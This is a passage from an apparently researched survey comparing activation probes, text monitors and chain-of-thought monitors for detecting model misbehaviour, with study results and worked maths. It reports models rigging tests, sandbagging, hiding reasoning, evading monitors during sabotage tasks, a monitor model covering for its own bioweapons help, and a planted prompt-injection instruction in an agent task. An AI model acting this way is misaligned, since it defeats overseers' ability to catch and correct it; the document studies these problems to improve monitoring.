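The measured advantage is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds and plotting the results on the test data, which tends to overstate the performance of the best point. A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the probe gives a disguised attack a very low score, the cascade never passes it to the language model, even though Flash alone missed half as many disguised attacks as the probe.

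Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade that doesn't need a second language model. It starts with a linear probe and stops if the estimated probability of harm is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds terms that depend on combinations of activations, one order at a time up to the fifth. The full classifier has 1.4 million weights, but the cascade stops early on so many prompts that it can use only slightly more computation on average than the linear probe. At that level of computation, it was often about as accurate as the full classifier.

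### Probes that needed samples from deployment

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm. They used training examples generated by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. GPT-4o also labelled the test data. They removed the examples it labelled ambiguous, which presumably made the test easier than ordinary use.

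The researchers fine-tuned some of the comparison language models on the same invented examples and only prompted the others, with no training examples. To get a graded score from a prompted model, they compared the probabilities it assigned to two prewritten continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

The ranking of probes and language models depended on the measure. By average AUROC, the best probes beat prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B but lost to the prompted 27- and 70-billion-parameter models. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also beat the probes at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

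The probes overtook prompted Llama-3.3-70B only after further training on labelled samples from the datasets used in the test, which stood in for deployment data. As few as 32 samples improved the probes, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't give the same samples to the fine-tuned language models. A probe trained on such samples can therefore beat a large prompted model that hasn't been given them, but the result doesn't show which would do better if both had them.

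They also tested a cascade, which sent the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. When it sent on 40% of conversations, the cascade matched a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read all of them, with about 2.5 times less computation. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved on the probe even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe, so the two probably make different mistakes. No cascade beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although some came close with much less computation.

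The median is a convenient cut-off in this study because half the test conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, perhaps 1% would be, and the doubtful cases might lie around the 98th percentile of probe scores. The cascade would still send the language model everything from the 30th to the 70th percentile, nearly all of it clearly harmless. An operator would need to place the band around the alarm threshold instead.

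### A test on the probes' home ground

Oldfield and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. They trained theirs on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written by people or models to evade safety filters. They compared the probes with prompted commercial models and two open safety classifiers on the dataset's 1,700 test prompts.

| Monitor | F1 | Number of weights |
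|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues' full classifier | 88.5% | 1.4 million |
| Linear probe | 86.9% | 5,377 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 86.6% | Unknown |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.2% | Unknown |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.0% | Unknown |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 76.9% | 8.0 billion |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 69.9% | 2.6 billion |

The linear probe leads GPT-4o mini by about 0.2 points, a gap that chance could easily produce on 1,700 prompts. The probes had trained on roughly 69,000 labelled prompts from the same dataset, while the commercial models had no such training and were given a single prompt that the researchers had made no particular effort to improve. The researchers list both caveats and call the comparison preliminary.

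The probes did much worse on other datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the linear probe caught 79% of toxic prompts, but its precision was only 33%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to differences in what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat labels "Show me some bikini wallpapers" as harmless, but the full classifier flagged it. The rarity of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, about 7% of the total, matters at least as much. The probe's FPR was 12.5%, and with the same FPR and recall, its precision on a balanced test set would be 86%. The commercial models weren't tested on ToxicChat, so we can't tell whether they would have matched the probes there.

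### What the comparisons held equal

The probes in most of these comparisons had labelled examples that the language models lacked.

| Comparison | Labelled examples for the probe | Labelled examples for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | About 3,200 | None |
| McKenzie and colleagues, invented examples | The full set | The same set if fine-tuned, none if prompted |
| McKenzie and colleagues, deployment samples | Invented examples and local samples | No local samples |
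| Oldfield and colleagues | About 69,000 from WildGuardMix | None from WildGuardMix |

Two papers from 2026 matched the training data more closely and reached different results. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trained both its probes and a fine-tuned text monitor on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of labelled prompts and responses. It tested them on text that the target model, Qwen2.5-32B, had written, so it is closer to output monitoring than the Gemini study. The probes were competitive with the text monitors and needed much less additional computation. The paper counts only the probes' own computation but a full extra reading for the text monitors, which is fair as long as the target model is already running.

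The language model did better in *D²-Monitor* (2026), a study of models that write by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. After fine-tuning on WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3-1B had an F1 of 80.4% on ToxicChat, compared with 71.6% to 75.3% for the paper's activation monitor. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama-Guard had 74.5% and the activation monitor had 66.8% to 70.5%. This is evidence that even a small language model can generalize to new data better than a probe can, though the target models are unusual and the paper describes the problem as open.

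Researchers also put different amounts of effort into their prompts. Kramár and colleagues tried nine, and McKenzie and colleagues tried several for each model. McKenzie and colleagues' probes needed deployment samples to beat prompting, while some of Tillman and Mossing's probes beat it without them. McKenzie and colleagues think this is partly because they optimised their prompts more carefully, and partly because Tillman and Mossing's training data was more like their test data.

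No useful language model runs on as few as the 5,400 multiplications a linear probe uses, so the two can't be compared directly at equal computation. A researcher can instead fix the total computation and compare the best ways to use it. Suppose the limit is 8% of the computation a 70-billion-parameter model would need to read every message. The operator could run a probe on every message and send 8% of them to that model, or have a 5.6-billion-parameter model read them all. In the closest test to this, McKenzie and colleagues found that a cascade usually had a higher AUROC than a language model alone for the same amount of computation. Their comparison doesn't show whether the cascade would also catch more high-stakes messages at a 1% FPR when such messages are rare.

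A budget should also include the cost of handling alarms. On short ordinary prompts, the Gemini study's selected probe had a false positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% for Flash. On a million such prompts, the probe would raise about 4,000 more false alarms. At one minute each, a person would need about 67 hours to review them, which could easily cost more than the computation the probe saves.

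## How much of a probe's success comes from the model's internals rather than the text?

A probe may beat a text monitor because it picked up something the target model computed but never wrote down, or because it classified the text better than the monitor did, since the activations also represent the text. The difference may not matter to an operator who wants a filter that takes little compute. But it matters a lot to someone who hopes to catch a model hiding its intentions, because a probe that relies only on information in the text will fail when the text looks innocent.

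### The case for looking inside

FAR.AI argues for the first explanation in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model that lies only when it expects not to be caught probably has to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is lying. If so, both should be represented somewhere in its activations. FAR.AI concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, so the argument applies better to planned deception than to trained habits.

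FAR.AI also doubts that language models make good monitors. If the monitor is weaker than the target, the target may persuade it to approve bad output. In one demonstration, a model solved a programming task by returning the single answer that the test expected, then defended the code at length. Llama-3.1-8B approved the code, although its instructions warned against this trick. A stronger monitor may not be trustworthy. FAR.AI built a version of Gemma-3-27B that judged dangerous responses accurately, except that it called its own help with bioweapons safe. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude in this way.

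These examples are weaker evidence for probes than they first appear. The fake solution was visible in the text, so a better reader could have caught it without activations. FAR.AI also gives no results for probes on the models it built, and it acknowledges that a probe can learn the wrong representation and then generalise badly.

### The information ceiling

A language model that processes the same tokens again gets the same activations, which is why researchers can rerun saved answers. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, but once it has chosen them they are part of the text, so the weights and the text together determine every activation. Gao draws out what this means for probes. Let O be everything the model had processed when the probe read it, A = f(O) the activations, and Y the label that the probe is trying to predict. Then

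I(Y; A | O) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because O already fixes A. Any probe h(A) can be rewritten as h(f(O)), which is a rule for classifying text. The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how stable probes are under small rounding differences between runs. These differences presumably contain no information about whether an output is false or harmful, so they don't help the probe.

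The ceiling applies to an ideal reader, and real readers can fall far below it. Suppose each text consists of two digits, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A text is bad if its digits differ. A model compares the digits and stores the result in one activation, so a probe on that activation has an AUROC of 1. A linear classifier that reads the two digits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever its weights, because knowing one digit doesn't help predict whether the two differ. Yet the probe has no information that the text lacks, and a reader who can compare two digits would also have an AUROC of 1.

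Real activations contain the results of much harder calculations, so a probe may need far fewer labelled examples and far less computation than a text classifier. The rule h(f(O)) also depends on the target model's weights. Someone with an open model can run the rule directly, but a reader without the weights would have to learn it from examples and might never have enough. A person trying to tell from "03-07" alone whether DeepSeek-V3 had stored Kalai's real birthday is in this position.

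Many text monitors also see less than the target model did. Suppose a hidden system prompt tells a chatbot to recommend one brand, and the monitor reads only the chatbot's replies. A probe might detect the instruction, because the activations depend on the system prompt. This would help the operator, but showing the monitor the system prompt might work just as well. Gao's rule is that a claim about activations has to disclose any such gap between what the model and the text monitor could read.

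Much of the dispute is about whether activations contain "privileged" information, but papers define the word differently. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) uses it for information that someone can get by inspecting internal states but not through black-box access. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) uses it for signals in one model's states that other models' states lack. Neither definition conflicts with the ceiling, because neither assumes a reader with the full text, the weights and unlimited computation. Researchers have to test by experiment whether activations are privileged in either sense, and the answer depends on which reader they choose for comparison.

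### Readers with only the transcript

Li and her co-authors tested verbalizers, which are language models that take another model's activations and answer questions about them. The questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the other model's input. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, without the activations.

The model that read the text did at least as well on average as the better of two verbalizers. With Llama-3.1-8B, both answered 64% of questions correctly, and with Ministral-8B, the text reader answered 68% correctly and the verbalizer 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This roughly matched the better verbalizer on most of the six kinds of question, although it did worse on others, such as those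 about an athlete's position (58% compared with 66%). A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, verbalizers that had knowledge the target lacked made up answers from it.

This is a strong criticism of the benchmarks but weak evidence about probes in general. A question about the currency of the United States doesn't require anything specific to the target model, so it can't show whether the activations hold more information than the text.

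Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, chose questions that do depend on the target. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function named randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min", and got its range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments, mostly from real user conversations, and asked a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

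The predictor always had the transcript. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations: a model that answers questions about them, a model that describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into labelled features. None of the tools helped. Across the settings tested on Gemma, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change the conclusion.

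The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words produced a cause-and-effect statement for only 0.6%. A transcript already contains both the parameter names and the mistake, so repeating them doesn't help much.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such training often leaves a concept, such as a secret word, in the activations that appears nowhere in the text. This fits with the information ceiling, because the secret is in the weights and a reader who has only the transcript can't see it. Because the training often creates this gap between activations and text, success on models with planted secrets may not carry over to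 ordinary behaviour.

The three tools were not trained on the answers to these questions, whereas a probe is normally trained on labelled examples of its task. A second experiment comes closer to a fair test of trained readers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the effects on the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had been trained on. A model predicting its own behaviour could use its internal states, while the other model could only read the transcript, but both predicted that behaviour equally well.

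### Probes on another model's activations

Ashuach et al. tested whether a probe could predict, from the question alone, if a target model would answer correctly. They trained one probe on the target's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. All the probes were trained on the same labels, which recorded whether the target was right. The other models had only the text, so the probes on their activations stand in for a text reader of about the target's ability, although this isn't a text-only comparison.

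On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Another model's activations did about as well for two of the three targets on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the same questions are hard for different models. Any two of their models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly also predicts well whether Llama will.

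They therefore looked at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the target's own activations did better on all three factual datasets, but not on mathematics. When the analysis also included activations from the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage for the three original targets was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The gap was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory.

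The result is evidence that models carry some information about their own success that other models lack. But judging from the published figures, the targets' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The comparison also puts the other models' probes at a disadvantage, because wherever two models disagree, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed is misleading about the target. An operator can't pick out these questions in advance, and the advantage mostly disappeared when all questions were included.

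Much of the probes' success also seems to come from detecting the topic. When the researchers reduced each question to its nouns and names, the probes kept a substantial part of their performance on the factual datasets and one of the two mathematics datasets.

### The same conversation, processed differently

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, ask a narrower question. They use the target model for every monitor, and vary whether the activations come from the conversation in which the behaviour occurred or from a slightly altered copy. (Oldfield also led the study of cascaded classifiers in the previous section.)

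The main task is to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The target model reads a forum post in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, and answers A for yes or B for no. The researchers run each post twice, once neutrally and once with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the author is in the wrong. They keep only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The label is 1 if the model answered differently without the hint and 0 if it gave the same answer. The monitor sees only the version with the hint and has to judge whether the hint changed the answer.

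The monitor is more flexible than an ordinary probe. It is a small set of trainable weights that the researchers add to the target model and switch on only after the conversation has ended. The model then reads the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and answers yes or no. The monitor can use the model's stored state for every earlier token at every layer, so the result doesn't depend on picking the right layer to probe. To check that such a monitor can read internal states, the researchers added either a random vector or its negative to the activations. The monitors learned to identify the sign, even though the text gave no clue to it.

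For each model, the researchers trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on three altered copies:

- a paraphrase, with the same meaning but different wording;
- the exact words of the conversation, packed into a single user message;
- the exact conversation, with a new system prompt stating that it is a replay.

Every monitor predicted the label from the original run, using the same training settings and about 7,000 to 8,000 examples per target model. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs and also includes two simpler methods.

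| What the detector uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own opinion, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
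| Gain over the best altered copy | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The original computation was best on every model, but only slightly. The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero on three of the models, and on Gemma-4-12B it runs from −0.002 to 0.010. These intervals may be a little too narrow, because the five runs reshuffled the same data and shared many examples. The gains are larger than they look, because there was little room for improvement. On Qwen3-32B, a gain of 0.014 means the monitor ranked about a third fewer pairs in the wrong order.

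The method based on answer probabilities is simple but performs well. It subtracts the log-probability of the hinted answer from that of the other answer, and it needs no training. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, the hint probably caused that preference. The method requires only gray-box access, yet its score matched the single-message monitor's on Qwen3-32B to two decimal places.

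It did not work as reliably on the second task, in which an agent decides whether to accept a proposed code change. The data the agent retrieves includes a planted instruction to accept. On Qwen3-14B, the answer probabilities scored only 0.56, while the monitor on the original computation scored 0.94 and the best altered copy, which had the new system prompt, scored 0.93. On Gemma-4-12B, the answer probabilities scored 0.82 and the monitor on the original computation scored 0.80, a difference that could easily be chance. The single-message copy did worse on this task, scoring 0.91 on Qwen and 0.74 on Gemma, but it also left out the agent's instructions for using tools, so it had lost some text as well as the original computation.

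### Close calls

The original computation helped more when paraphrasing changed the effect of the hint, which happened in 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test examples. In these examples, the model followed the hint in both wordings, but without the hint it gave different answers to the original and the paraphrase. All the methods did worse on these examples than on the rest, and the answer probabilities did much worse, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower. The monitor on the original computation had the highest average on every model.

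The monitor trained on paraphrases is bound to perform poorly here, since it reads activations from a version in which the hint had a different effect. The other two copies are a fairer comparison because they keep the original wording. They plausibly do worse because the model is close to undecided in these cases, so even a new system prompt shifts its internal leaning enough to matter. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

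In another experiment on Qwen3-14B, the monitors received only the neutral conversation and had to predict whether a hint would change the answer. The original computation also helped in this case, so the advantage doesn't depend on monitoring the model while it follows the hint.

The study measures how much an operator loses by rerunning the conversation in a different context. All three altered copies still pass through the target model, so their monitors benefit from its weights, its knowledge and much of the same processing. A text monitor has no activations to use, so one can't conclude from the small gains that it would have done almost as well.

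The researchers computed even the "original" activations by running the saved tokens through the model again. On Qwen3-14B, this worked almost exactly as well as using activations from the live run, as expected from the information ceiling. An investigator with the weights and a complete log can therefore study a model's internals after the event.

The setting is artificial in other ways. The model chose between two single-token answers, with its chain of thought disabled, and no model had more than 32 billion parameters. The code task could not include the two larger models because they almost always accepted the changes or almost always rejected them. A long agent run has many more places where information could be hidden, and the probability of one token would be a much poorer summary of the run.

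### Choosing the comparator

A text comparator has to read everything the target model has processed when the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, compares probes with a classifier based on word counts in the prompt. The probes are only modestly better before the model reasons but much better afterwards, which the paper takes as a sign that reasoning adds information that isn't in the prompt. That is probably true, but the classifier wasn't given the reasoning. With it, the classifier might have closed much of the gap, and a language model might have closed more.

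The detectors also have to judge the same items. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with text monitors on agents that attempt sabotage, and its title claims that probes catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. In one of its two settings, the probes scored every step, while the black-box monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one, to save money, and sometimes refused to score those. Each detector's results come from the steps it scored. The better comparison is between the probes and the paper's "self-monitor", which reads the text of every step.

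A claim that a detector needs activations should also be tested against detectors that use token probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a simple confidence score, computed from the probabilities of the generated tokens, beat activation probes at detecting hallucinations on most of the small open models it tested. But the probes could give a score before the model had written anything.

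The right comparator depends on the claim.

| Claim | Comparator |
|---|---|
| The activations contain a usable signal | Chance, on held-out data |
| A probe is the better choice for an operator | The best text monitor the operator could afford |
| The probe detects something that capable readers of the text miss | A strong language model, trained on the same labels, that reads every token the target had processed |
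| The signal is specific to the target model | The same kind of probe on another model that reads the same text |
| The original run matters | The same text, rerun through the target in a different context |

FAR.AI's hope corresponds to the third row. The comparator in that row should be at least as capable as the target model, because a probe draws on the target's abilities. If a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model beats a word-count classifier, it may be simply because the large model is better at interpreting text. The comparator also needs the probe's training labels, which most of the language models in the previous section's comparisons lacked.

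Among the studies above, the cross-training experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to this standard, and it found no advantage from using a model's own internals. But it used two 8-billion-parameter models and tested ordinary behaviour that involved no concealment. A direct test of FAR.AI's argument would use models that conceal something and include cases where the trained text reader does no better than chance. If a probe succeeded on those cases, with labels that don't depend on what the text reveals, that would be good evidence that it had detected something no reader available in practice could find in the text.

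## What does a monitor gain from reading the chain of thought?

A text monitor can do much better if it sees the target model's reasoning as well as the result. For example, a model given an impossible programming task might pass the tests by rigging them. The code may look like an ordinary fix, but the model may have written in its reasoning that it was going to trick the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) introduces evaluations of this kind and defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of a model's actions, such as whether it is cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the target model. A monitor that doesn't understand French gains nothing from a model's reasoning in French, even if the model openly states its plan to cheat.

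### Three views of the same run

Guan and colleagues show the monitor one of three views of a run:

- **Action-only:** the tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer.
- **Chain-of-thought-only:** the reasoning, without any of those.
- **All-messages:** the entire run.

The action-only view approximates what monitors would still have if models stopped reasoning in readable text. The chain-of-thought-only view shows how informative the reasoning is on its own. OpenAI generally uses the all-messages view in practice.

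Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe the action-only view differently, as one where the monitor sees both the chain of thought and the action. That would make the action-only view the same as the all-messages view. But their action-only scores are less than half their all-messages scores, so the description is probably a mistake.

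### Scoring a monitor with hints

Researchers usually can't tell why a model gave an answer, so it's hard to label the monitor's verdicts right or wrong. A hint experiment, like the sycophancy test in the previous section, partly solves this. In this version, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is D". The monitor reads each run and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In every run, Guan and colleagues tell the monitor that the model received the hint, even when it didn't, so that the monitor's instructions are the same in both cases.

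Suppose the model knows nothing about the question and guesses among four options. Without the hint, it picks the hinted option in 25 of 100 runs. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80 of 100 runs and guesses in the other 20, which adds 5 more matches by luck. The researchers can't see which matches were lucky. They see only that the matches rose from 25 to 85, so the hint must have caused at least 60 of the 85 (assuming that it never makes the model less likely to pick the hinted option). The minimum share of matches caused by the hint is

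R = (P(match | hint) − P(match | no hint)) / P(match | hint)

which is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. The monitorability score used by MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitors that read the chain of thought, is

score = min(1, share of matching answers flagged / R)

as Wang and colleagues restate it. If the monitor flags 40 of the 85 matching answers, the share is 0.47 and the score is 0.67.

This score overstates the monitor's performance, because the hint actually influenced 80 answers and the monitor found only half of them. A monitor that flagged 60 would get a perfect score while missing 20. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score too. Guan and colleagues multiply the same quantity by a term that falls when the monitor flags runs without a hint, or runs in which the model had the hint but chose another answer. Bürger, Komorowski and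 colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, leave this term out. They point out that a hint may have influenced the model even when it chose another answer, so such runs are not reliable examples of "no influence". Two papers can therefore report different quantities for the same experiment under the name "monitorability score".

### What each view was worth

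Wang and colleagues tested looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. They used eight tasks based on MonitorBench, with a Qwen model as the monitor. In five tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included an extra condition that the model should take into account. The table gives the monitorability scores when nobody told the model to hide anything. The scores for the two groups are averages of the published results.

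| Model and tasks | Action-only | Chain-of-thought-only | All-messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, all eight | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B, user's guess | 5.7% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| Ouro-2.6B, extra condition | 86.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B, all eight | 33.0% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B, user's guess | 8.9% | 53.9% | 57.7% |
| Ouro-1.4B, extra condition | 73.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

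Reading the chain of thought doubles a monitor's average score, and reading the actions as well adds only about 2.5 points. But the benefit of the chain of thought in a benchmark depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A model that copies the user's correct guess gives the same answer as one that solves the problem, so a monitor that sees only the actions has almost no evidence of the copying. An extra condition often leaves traces in the final answer, so the reasoning adds much less in that case.

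These scores also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Wang and colleagues describe running each question four times. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time. Over four runs with the hint and four without, the hint would still appear to help on 36% of such questions by chance. A monitor that correctly flagged nothing would score zero on them. The comparison in the table includes only questions on which the hint appeared to help at all three loop settings tested, which would reduce that 36% to about 5%.

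Guan and colleagues found the same ranking with larger models and a wider range of tests. The monitor that read only actions did moderately well, the one that read only the chain of thought did much better, and the one that read all messages did best. They also found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

### When reasoning can improve a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask when the chain of thought can help at all. They write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor is looking for. The uplift is

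δ = (accuracy of the best monitor that reads X and Z) − (accuracy of the best monitor that reads only X)

Suppose a model rigs the tests in 40% of its runs on some task. A monitor given only the task does best by always answering "not rigged", which is right 60% of the time. If the reasoning always reveals the rigging, a monitor that reads it can be right every time, an uplift of 40 percentage points.

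The uplift can't be negative, and it has an upper limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it adds 0.02 nats, for example, the uplift is at most 20 points.

The chain of thought can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output, but that isn't enough. A model's reasoning might settle whether its program will use a loop or recursion and reveal nothing about whether the program will cheat. If a model needs its chain of thought to solve a task, the reasoning must be informative about the output, but perhaps not about the property the monitor is looking for. Researchers sometimes show that a model has this need and take it as a sign that the task is easy to monitor, which doesn't follow.

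Even information about the right property may not raise accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs. Its reasoning looks suspicious in 20% of runs, and it cheats in 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Since it cheats in less than half of each group, "not cheating" is always the best guess, and the uplift from reading the reasoning is zero, although the formula would allow up to 44 points. Yet a monitor that flagged the suspicious runs would catch 80% of the cheating, with an FPR of 13%. For rare behaviour, the TPR at a fixed FPR is therefore a better measure of how much the reasoning helps a monitor.

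The definition of uplift compares the chain of thought with the prompt, not with the actions. Anwar and colleagues assume that the monitored property depends only on the prompt and the output, as "this code cheats" does. If the assumption holds, an ideal monitor that read the output would not need the reasoning. The reasoning helps if the monitor has to judge before the output exists, or if it isn't good enough to recognise cheating from the code alone. The hint experiments instead test what caused an answer, which can differ between two identical answers.

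### The shortfall of real monitors, and what activations could add

Real monitors do worse than the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues show that the difference in accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far the real monitor's probabilities are from the ideal ones. They split ε into two parts. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting what the target model will do after a given chain of thought, such as failing to predict what code will follow "use the earlier shortcut". The elicitation error is its error in judging a known output, such as correctly predicting hard-coded answers but not classifying them as cheating.

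Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to reason in a hidden code. If a model did reason that way, using the same model as the monitor would remove the information gap but not the elicitation error, and a model that misbehaves might not judge its own misbehaviour reliably.

The same limit applies to a probe that reads the activations after the chain of thought ends and before the output begins. By the information ceiling from the previous section, no such probe can be more accurate than the best possible monitor of the prompt and reasoning. A probe can therefore beat a real monitor by no more than the gap between that monitor and the best possible one, which is at most √(2ε). If the best possible monitor would be right 90% of the time and the real one is right 82% of the time, a probe can be at most 8 percentage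 points more accurate than the real one, though in practice nobody can measure the 90% directly.

This limit doesn't apply when the monitor reads only a summary of the reasoning, as outsiders often have to with commercial models.

### Rating the reasoning instead of the monitor

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a test that is easier to run and involves no misbehaviour and no monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro rates chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, which has to be in the language of the prompt. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. A complete derivation in Chinese, in reply to an English question, would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage.

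They rated only correct answers to hard questions. The model presumably had to reason to get these right, so any steps missing from the chain of thought should be ones it used but didn't write down. To check the ratings, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or translating it into an invented language sharply lowered legibility, and deleting steps lowered coverage.

All five models tested scored very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% of the maximum for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B scored lowest on both, at 97.3% and 95.3%.

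These ratings can be nearly perfect even when a monitor would fail. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes out a full derivation, the text deserves a 4 for coverage because a reader could reach the answer from it, but a monitor looking for the hint's influence would find nothing. A monitor can also succeed on text that gets a low rating, for example if the model admits to cheating in the one readable sentence of a garbled chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues intend the ratings to help developers track the effects of their design decisions, and recommend separate tests against models that try to evade monitors.

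### Reasoning that is necessary but incomplete

Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions because earlier work suggested that a model has to reveal its reasoning when it needs that reasoning to reach the answer. On this view, monitoring fails mainly when the chain of thought justifies an answer the model had already reached.

Bürger and colleagues found failures that this can't explain. One of their tests used medical diagnoses that the models had less than a 1% probability of giving without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned their influence. (These are minimum figures for the same reason that the hint in the earlier example caused at least 60 matches.)

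A model may need its chain of thought for one part of a problem and not for another. In an example from the paper, a model has to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but can take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only when a model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the property being monitored. A long plan for sabotage might meet this condition, but a slight bias wouldn't, and simple lies may not. In tests where a model's tools failed and it only had to claim that it had done the task, Guan and colleagues found some lies that their monitor could not detect from the reasoning.

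*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Frontier language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks, and neither did human reviewers. Because the tasks focus on cases where reading the reasoning fails, they don't show how common such cases are.

### Why a monitorability score changes

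On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations too.

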